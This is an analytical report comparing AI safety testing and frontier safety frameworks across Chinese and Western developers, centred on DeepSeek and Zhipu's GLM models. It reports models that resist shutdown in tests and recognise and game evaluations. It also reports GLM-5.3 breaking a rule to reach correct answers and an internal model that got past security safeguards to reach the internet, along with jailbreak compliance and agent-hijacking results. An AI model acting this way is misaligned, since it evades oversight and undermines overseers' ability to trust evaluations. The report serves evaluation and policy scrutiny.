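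Concordia AI reported that by May 2026 the trends had diverged, with safeguards against misuse improving and safety on loss of control stagnating. Fangcun's results show how both can be true of the same model. A developer can train a model to refuse to write malware without changing what it does when a shutdown interrupts its work.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". The size of the rise may partly reflect new tests or a new scale, so comparing models within version 2.0 is safer than comparing them with the 2025 figures. Crossing a threshold on the platform does not prevent a developer from releasing a model.

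### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0

CAICT has an official standing that Fangcun and Concordia AI lack. Its results can reach the officials who write the rules, and it does not depend on one developer's fees as a small consultancy might. But its ministry also wants Chinese AI companies to succeed, and CAICT helps run the industry's pledge scheme, so it has less reason than a foreign government to publicise a Chinese company's failures.

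On 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, its largest revision since it launched the benchmark in 2024. The original version covered three subjects: harmful content, resistance to attack, and safety in applications. *AI Safety in China #26* lists three additions:

- Frontier safety, which includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- Safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
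- The safety of agents and the platforms that run them

On paper, this brings the benchmark of CAICT, a state institute, much closer to what Concordia AI tested in V4 Pro. The benchmark now officially includes loss of control, which the revised Chinese pledge of July 2025 does not mention.

CAICT's tests have been narrower than its plans. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, although the 2024 version of the benchmark already covered more. Its first results for 2026 were about agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new benchmark.

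Those results show a useful difference between what a model writes and what it does. A phone assistant might refuse to write an abusive message but still follow a malicious instruction to delete somebody's files. Older chatbot tests would have missed the deletion.

CAICT usually leaves out company names, which may encourage more companies to take part. Officials can still see weaknesses that many products share, but a company with a poor result faces no public pressure to improve.

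### Tests by foreign governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek has since released successors to all three models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

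DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to United Daily News' *美國政府發布報告 指DeepSeek存在多重缺陷與風險*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

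TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. That was the right test for a company planning to run the models on its own computers. The comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4 was less fair, because outsiders can reach those models only through their developers' services, and protections on those services may have caused some of the difference. A comparison with only gpt-oss, an open-weight model, would have been fairer to DeepSeek.

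CAISI has little reason to flatter DeepSeek and has more resources than most private testers, but it is part of the US government, and the United States is competing with China in AI. Its evaluation described the models as an adversary's AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's positions on political questions. That may matter to users, but it is a separate issue from whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and combining the two in a summary makes the safety evidence harder to judge.

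The jailbreak result is still hard to dismiss as politically motivated. DeepSeek had itself reported in its papers that its model was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than equivalent models from other companies, and other researchers can repeat the test because the weights are public. The political background is a better reason to question which tests CAISI chose and how it presented them than to doubt its figures.

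In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the model did well. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's technical report had described the model as competitive with frontier American models, but V4 Pro did worse on some benchmarks that the report had left out. These included a test of cyber skills and a set of software engineering tasks that CAISI had kept private so that no developer could train on them.

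A company selling a model wants it to look close to the frontier, but under release rules like DeepSeek's, the company faces fewer safety conditions if the model looks less capable at hacking. Private benchmarks chosen by outsiders make it harder for a company to exaggerate or understate its model's abilities.

The joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 found it to be about six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's gap was two months larger, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the frontier moved between the tests. Both figures measure ability, so they do not show whether either model is better or worse than its rivals at refusing dangerous requests.

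### When a model recognises the test

All these tests rely on models behaving much the same when nobody is testing them, which has become less safe to assume. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reported in June 2026 on work by a research lab in Singapore, which found that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

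Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly reported in late November that some leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, could recognise safety tests, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação*. So the problem extends beyond China and beyond one company's training methods.

On standard benchmarks for shutdown resistance and for agents acting against their users, Concordia AI saw frequent signs that models recognised they were being tested, and it advises care in interpreting the scores. Fangcun also said that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

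A model that recognizes a test can look safer or more dangerous than it is. It might behave better because it has learned that testers reward caution, or it might treat an obviously invented scenario as a game and do things that it would not do in a real office.

If V4.1 Flash had recognised half of Fangcun's tests, its average of 39 per cent would be consistent with disabling the software in anywhere from zero to 78 per cent of the tests it did not recognise. The rate in those tests would be 78 per cent if the model always allowed the shutdown when it recognised a test, and zero if it disabled the software only when it recognised one.

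The next table gives the worst case for different shares of recognised tests. The shares are invented, and the calculation assumes the model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test.

| Share of tests recognised | Highest rate in the other tests if the average is 39% | Highest rate in the other tests if the average is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2% |
| 25% | 52% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 78% | 4% |
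| 90% | Not possible: even 100% gives an average of only 10% | 20% |

The 2 per cent result is reassuring if the model recognised half the tests or fewer, but much less so if it recognised nearly all of them. Testers can estimate the share by reading the model's written reasoning, as Concordia AI did in its audit of the logs. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so this estimate is likely to be too low.

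This problem affects some findings more than others. A model that finds a serious software flaw during a test has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. Concordia AI's finding that V4 Pro can help users exploit vulnerabilities is therefore more reliable than its finding that the model cannot complete an attack by itself.

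Changing who pays the tester would not solve this, since a model can recognise an independent test as easily as a commissioned one. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare runs in which a model showed signs of recognising the test with runs in which it did not. Developers could also publish what they see in real use. DeepSeek, for example, can observe how agents on its service respond when users interrupt them. A figure from those logs, checked by an outsider, would be better evidence of shutdown behaviour than another staged test.

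## Zhipu AI's record from the Seoul pledge to GLM-5.3

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but when the Future of Life Institute last checked, in June 2026, the company had not published the safety framework it had promised. In August it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one test of how well models build attacks, the released model did almost as well as a model that the American developer Anthropic had withheld from the general public in April.

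### Where the company comes from

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and the company has released GLM models since March 2021, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Several of the Chinese scientists who have warned about AI also work at Tsinghua, so Zhipu has had experts nearby whom it could consult. But the connection makes Tsinghua a less independent judge of Zhipu's models, which matters because Tsinghua researchers later helped to test GLM-5.3.

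In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Zhipu is therefore unlikely to give American government testers an unreleased model. The listing came about a month before the Seoul framework was due, but it doesn't excuse Zhipu's failure to publish one, because Zhipu could have done so on its own website.

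On 8 January 2026 Zhipu became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, with a listing in Hong Kong. Investors valued it at about $7 billion then and about $65 billion by mid-July, roughly 620 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Shareholders who pay such a price expect very fast growth, and Zhipu had also announced plans to raise more money in Shanghai, so it had strong reasons not to hold back a flagship model for long.

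### A promise without the document

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release that announced the Seoul commitments. As developers move towards artificial general intelligence, he wrote, "it is imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures". He wanted these measures to align AI systems with human values but did not mention thresholds or the framework that his company had just agreed to publish. In the same release, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was more specific, calling it essential to assess risks throughout an AI system's life and to set thresholds that keep it under human control.

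Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline. Early that year, METR listed it among seven signatories without a framework. The Future of Life Institute still found none in December 2025, although Zhipu had said it intended to write a plan for existential risks to humanity. By June 2026 the framework was almost 16 months late.

The exception for models behind the frontier was a reasonable excuse for not running every test on a weak model in 2024, but it did not cover the missing framework, which signatories had promised by a fixed date regardless of their models' capabilities. The excuse also weakened as the models improved. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Zhipu released it in June 2026.

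Company size does not explain the delay very well either. METR's early list already included a published policy from Magic, an American start-up that joined the commitments nine months after Zhipu.

### What GLM-5.2 would refuse

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu might use on its website. It tested the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and its resistance to hijacking:

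| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests, with and without publicly known jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building exploits | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology | A private set of questions | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Agent hijacking | Automated attacks refined over many rounds | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |

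An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner never intended. In CAISI's 30 requests, the user's malicious purpose was obvious. In the ten longer tasks, the model received a flawed program and the patch that fixes it, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. Security staff also build exploits this way to show that a flaw is serious. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend more on how someone presents a request than on how dangerous the resulting code would be.

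SaferAI, a French non-profit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or biology tasks, a worse result than CAISI's. The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's exploit tasks than CAISI's openly malicious requests.

The biology comparison is a little unfair to Zhipu, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer protections switched on. But it reflects the choice a would-be attacker has between the two kinds of model. CAISI also calls its results a lower bound on misuse, because it tried only prompts and did not retrain the model.

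CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities roughly matched those of the best models released four months earlier. Zhipu had reported no cyber scores or safeguard results, so users had to rely on outside evaluators to learn whether GLM-5.2 would help an attacker.

### Tang Jie's case for openness

In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, defended open models in an internal memo that Bloomberg reviewed, arguing that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible instead of being controlled by a select few (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Tang wrote that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Some of these four premises support his conclusion better than others.

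If more people can use a strong model, more of them can find and repair flaws. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in that same month. GLM-5.2 does security work when asked, which looks bad in CAISI's exploit tests but helped here.

But attackers can participate too. They need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to get a repair to everyone who uses the software. The premise is strongest where software makers fix flaws quickly. It is much weaker for biology, because a city cannot protect its residents against a new pathogen overnight.

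Tang is right that sharing models prevents a few companies from controlling who may use advanced AI. It can also spread knowledge about safety if developers publish what they know, but Zhipu shared the weights of GLM-5.2 without any results from tests of its safeguards.

CAISI's test shows that open weights help with oversight, since Zhipu could not restrict what the testers saw. But CAISI published its assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the release, when people already had copies. If overseers are to prevent harm as well as describe it, they need access before the public does, which means withholding the weights from the public at least temporarily.

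**Barriers.** Tang has a point that restrictions don't last, since open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. But a few months can be useful to defenders. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this let the defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic has an interest in defending restricted access, but the head start is plausible.

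Tang also had an interest in the outcome, because Zhipu could lose customers if China limited overseas access to the country's best open models. Popa notes that Tang's memo appeared shortly after Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering such limits.

Tang's argument supports releasing many current models, especially when defenders get them first, but it does not justify releasing every model Zhipu might train. Colville reports that Tang's stated goals are AI that can improve itself and superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. With systems like these, oversight after release might come too late.

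### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

About a month after the memo, on 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

Zhipu cited its own test results as the reason for caution. The table's figures for the two GLM models come from the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, give the same scores for GLM-5.3 and compare them with those of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

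| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Attack tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. Baptista and Chen point out that nobody had independently verified the scores at launch. The scores still look credible, because CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 24.4 per cent that Zhipu later reported for the same model.

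On the card, Zhipu describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts may be true if Zhipu wanted the model to get better at finding flaws and was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them. A company that trains a model to find weaknesses should still expect some of that skill to be useful to attackers, so it needs to set a limit before training starts.

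GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu says all the improvement came from later training. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could, in principle, train a copy to have similar abilities. Most criminals could not afford to do this, so the delay still had some value.

Zhipu said it had added three protections, which *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists. Only one of them remains in the downloaded model:

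| Protection | On Zhipu's own service | In the downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Yes | No |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Yes | No |
| Training to refuse malicious tasks | Yes | Yes, but others can weaken it |

### What the delay achieved

A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. No published rule required the delay, and it was an advance on Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.2, which the company released without reporting any cyber tests.

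*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Zhipu's partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and five security companies, including Qi An-Xin and Venustech. Zhipu and these partners used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, and rated more than 1,000 of them medium to high risk.

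The article describes this work as red-teaming, but GLM-5.3 was attacking other companies' products rather than being attacked itself. The vulnerability count shows that the model is very capable and that defenders can use it, but not whether it refuses criminals' requests or how it behaves after retraining. A good safety report would give those results separately.

Two weeks also left very little time for repairs. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If GLM-5.3 had found a new flaw in a widely used phone system on the day of the announcement, many phones would probably still have been vulnerable when the weights came out. The partners may have started earlier, which would have given software makers more time, but the public delay alone could not protect most users.

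Zhipu also announced at the start how long the delay would be. It could presumably have extended the delay after a terrible result, but it did not say what result would justify an extension. The plan for GLM-5.4 is better in this respect because Zhipu has set no date for releasing the weights and can wait until the safety work is finished.

After the delay, anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for building exploits. By early December, GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month. One user can download a model many times, so fewer people may have copies, but a recall could still achieve little.

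The licence hardly restricts access either. It requires a review only for the largest providers. noze's *GLM-5.3* calls this review a "discretionary authorisation" and notes that any European company of normal size falls below the revenue threshold for it. Zhipu released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, which requires no review.

### The vulnerability ledger

Zhipu published a list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, which let outsiders check its claims about the model. Security researchers could look up individual entries and see when each software maker released a fix. Zhipu later removed the list in favour of state databases. The total of 2,436 flaws does not by itself show whether they were serious or whether Zhipu had told the software makers.

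Chinese rules control how researchers and companies disclose vulnerabilities, so legal pressure is a likely explanation for the removal. But Colville cites no order to Zhipu, and the company may have decided by itself that a state database was safer than its own page.

Official databases are a normal place to publish software flaws. Who learns of a flaw before it becomes public matters more. If Zhipu reports a new Windows vulnerability to Microsoft and a Chinese database at the same time, Microsoft can start fixing it. If only the Chinese authorities know about it for some weeks, they could use it to attack foreign systems, and other countries would have good reason to worry. Zhipu could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the date it told each software maker.

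### The work with Concordia AI

Zhipu's staff helped Concordia AI write guidance on open-weight models. This guidance is the closest thing to a framework that carries Zhipu's name, but it does not bind the company. Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 fits the guidance in one respect, the staged release, but the model card has neither a misuse threshold nor a retraining test. The card came out before the guidance, so Zhipu's next model will be a better test of whether the company follows the guidance.

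The Concordia AI researcher's praise for the delay may well be justified, but it came from an organisation that works with Zhipu.

### What testers found in the released model

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

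Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent). Claude Mythos Preview had managed 56, or 14 per cent (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference of six is too small to show that either model is better, because chance alone could easily move a total of 50 by about seven.

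A 12 per cent success rate is more serious than it may sound, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Real attempts on the same flaw are not independent, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so this figure is only illustrative.

Anthropic's other results varied widely:

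- On Anthropic's private benchmark of 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent. GLM-5.2 had not solved any of those tasks.
- Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit. A malicious web page could have used it to read files on a visitor's computer.
- The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, at a cost of 20.40 dollars.

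The last result makes the loose licence on GLM-5.3-Flash harder to defend. The flaws were already known, so people who had updated their software should have been safe, but many people update late, and this kind of exploit had become quick to build. Anthropic's researchers were experts who knew what to ask for, so a beginner might not get the same result in 20 minutes.

Fasano and colleagues also found that people could bypass or remove the model's safeguards. They conclude that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", which is hard to reconcile with the three protections Zhipu had announced. Part of the explanation may be that screening and monitoring protect only Zhipu's own service. But Zhipu had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and having safeguards that fail under attack is different from having none, so "weak safeguards" would be a fairer description.

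Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments think open weights are dangerous. The exploit counts deserve more trust than Anthropic's general verdict because ExploitBench is public and others can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test. Anthropic also reported an unflattering result, that a free model had nearly matched one it had thought too risky for general release. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

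The security research firm Irregular then tested the model in simulated networks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though this doesn't show how reliably GLM-5.3 could repeat them. It refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different assessment, so the two scores are only a rough measure of the gap between the models.

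Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to, and reached correct answers that way. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these violations came from different evaluations than the attacks, and they do not show that the model will attack a network against its user's wishes. But they do show that a model can get a high score while breaking a rule, without the score revealing it, which matters to anyone who relies on a benchmark to choose a model.

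| Tester | Main result for GLM-5.3 | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks; about four months behind US leaders | Part of a government competing with China |
| Anthropic | 50 exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview | Competitor of Zhipu |
| Irregular | Three of 13 attacks completed; no refusals | Small number of scenarios |

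The three agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at cyberattacks for a model that anyone can download. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings.

### Zhipu against each Seoul clause

The marks below are based on what Zhipu has shown in public, so the company may have done private work on clauses marked "not met". Clause VI is marked "unclear" because Zhipu could have assigned responsibility for safety without announcing it. Publishing a framework with clear thresholds could improve several of the marks.

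| Commitment | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Not met | METR found none in early 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found none up to June 2026 |
| I. Assess risks before release | Partly met | Zhipu and outside partners tested GLM-5.3's cyber abilities before releasing the weights; its model card has no biology results |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Not met | No known threshold; Zhipu did not say what result would extend the two-week delay |
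| III. Explain the safeguards | Partly met | Zhipu named three protections for GLM-5.3, but did not show that they keep risk below a set level |
| IV. Have a process for stopping | Not met | Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 but has no known rule for withholding a model permanently |
| V. Keep improving methods | Met | Staged release of GLM-5.3, joint guidance with Concordia AI, and further safety work before releasing GLM-5.4's weights |
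| VI. Assign roles and resources | Unclear | No published framework that sets them out |
| VII. Report publicly | Partly met | Zhipu published cyber scores and reasons for the delay, but removed the vulnerability ledger and put no safeguard results on the model card |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Partly met | The security partners are known, but not what they concluded about the model's safeguards |

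## How the Chinese frameworks compare with Western ones

DeepSeek's policy covers most of the dangers named in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all four leave the final decision to the company. They differ most clearly in how they account for competitors. DeepSeek's levels fall automatically when other companies release stronger models, while the Western companies keep their levels fixed but allow themselves exceptions. The other leading Chinese developers have no known framework.

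### Six frameworks on the same questions

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework with two danger levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a Risk Management Framework that is weaker than the other three.

Most entries for the Western companies describe the frameworks in use on 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and include its reviewers' criticisms. Companies can revise their frameworks at any time.

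| Question | DeepSeek | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Cyber; chemical and biological; manipulation; loss of control | The same, with biology and chemistry separate | Include chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Chemical and biological; cyber; AI self-improvement | Include cyber, manipulation, misalignment, automated AI research | Misuse; loss of control |
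| Type of threshold | Comparison with other models, then red lines | Red and yellow lines | Mostly qualitative | Two fixed capability levels | Fixed capability levels | Some thresholds |
| Effect of crossing it | Stricter checks; at the top level, no open weights without a safety margin | Stronger safeguards; in the red zone, possible halt | Stronger safeguards; may consider a pause, depending on rivals | Safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | Stronger safeguards and security | No procedure linking it to release |
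| Who decides | Ethics committee | The developer that adopts it | Company, with a Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, which can override its safety advisers | Unclear who can halt a release | No defined authority |
| Internal use | Outside the release levels | Red zone can restrict development | 14-day research limit, announced separately | Covered at Critical | Covered | None known |
| Protection of weights | General promise against theft | Left to the adopting developer | Isolated training clusters (November 2026) | Security controls at both levels | Security levels adapted from RAND, a US think tank | Promise to stop non-state thieves |
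| Outside checks | Outside results summarised in model cards | Left to the adopting developer | Outside review of risk reports and compliance | Outside testers, some paid | Outside testers, some paid; no audit | No audit body |
| Publication | Summary of policy; reasons in model cards | Full text and test reports | Full text and risk reports | Full text and system cards | Full text and model cards | Full text |
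| Who can change it | DeepSeek | The laboratory and Concordia AI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |

The lists of risks overlap heavily, but DeepSeek's has no separate entry for AI that speeds up AI research. The three leading Western developers treat this as a danger in itself, because such a system could help build more capable successors faster than people can check them. DeepSeek could assess it under loss of control. DeepSeek also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks in 2025 and left to its other policies.

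DeepSeek is also fairly clear about who decides, since its ethics committee must approve weight releases at the middle level. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without top executives' agreement, and they criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews test results. DeepSeek's committee is also made up of employees, so it is not necessarily independent.

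DeepSeek's safety margin is vague, and so are parts of the Western frameworks. The reviewers found few quantitative thresholds in any of the published frameworks, so outsiders can rarely tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that none of the nine companies they graded had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it. The Shanghai laboratory is uncertain about biology partly because it lacks such evidence, and the leading Western developers lack it too.

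Anthropic's framework is strongest on outside review. It commits the company to letting third parties check whether it followed its own procedures, which DeepSeek has not promised. However, one reviewer complained that Anthropic had no independent audit of its safety evaluations.

### One dangerous model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer trains a model that can automate serious cyberattacks. Someone names a target, and the model finds an unknown flaw, writes an exploit and breaks in without further help.

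Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI would compare the model with fixed descriptions of two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards should be.

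Under DeepSeek's policy, the model would be at L3, the top level, if no one else had anything better at hacking.

Under the Shanghai framework, such a complete attack tool would probably be in the red zone unless the developer could restrict access tightly.

| Stage | DeepSeek | Shanghai framework | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | No release level applies | Red zone can restrict it | Critical-level safeguards |
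| Website or API | Red-line analysis | Stronger safeguards in yellow; restrictions in red | Safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
| Open weights | None without a documented margin | Staged or restricted in yellow; none in red unless a re-evaluation allows it | OpenAI keeps its flagship weights closed |
| A rival publishes stronger weights | Level falls to L1 | Same lines, though the estimate of added risk may fall | Level stays; OpenAI may relax its safeguards |

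OpenAI faced this decision in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level, and two days later it began a limited rollout. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

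DeepSeek's policy could have led to much the same outcome. That outcome would have been harder to justify under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. To release Astra under that framework, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards brought the risk down to medium, which it might have done.

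The largest practical difference between the two companies' texts is that OpenAI's framework covers some models before release, while DeepSeek's release levels do not (first row of the table). This matters for incidents involving internal models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal OpenAI model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September.

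But OpenAI's practice has been weaker than its text suggests. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing that late can't protect the developer from a model that is dangerous to use internally.

### Western promises that became weaker

A company's promise to stop is only useful if it still applies when stopping is expensive. Four Western developers have loosened theirs.

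Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on its competitors. One reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because other companies had treated Anthropic's policy as a model.

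The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own. OpenAI can change its safeguard requirements in response to what competitors do.

A reasonable argument for these exceptions is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if two companies each promise to pause only if the other does, they can keep their promises either by pausing together or by both carrying on. Without a way to coordinate, they will probably carry on, since neither wants to lose customers. This is why the reviewers warn of a race to the bottom.

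DeepSeek's relative levels create a similar problem, because its conditions can relax without anyone having to ask for an exception. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce that it is adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's rule is better because it makes the company explain itself. DeepSeek could adopt the same rule and keep its levels if it announced each time a competitor's release lowered a model's level and explained why it considered the model safe.

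Most Chinese developers never published a promise to pause, so critics cannot accuse them of a similar retreat. That isn't a point in their favour, and the three that signed the Seoul commitments had accepted a duty to halt.

### The slowdown announced on 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though its weakened policy did not require this. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its general abilities from a huge collection of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, Business Standard reports.

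UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

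The pause is partial because smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic would have trained in those six weeks. But the pause does not depend on anyone else stopping, which makes it a stronger step than the one described in version 3.0.

Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During this period, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. This is meant to slow the process in which AI helps build more capable AI. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 was just as long, but it restricted public access rather than the company's own research.

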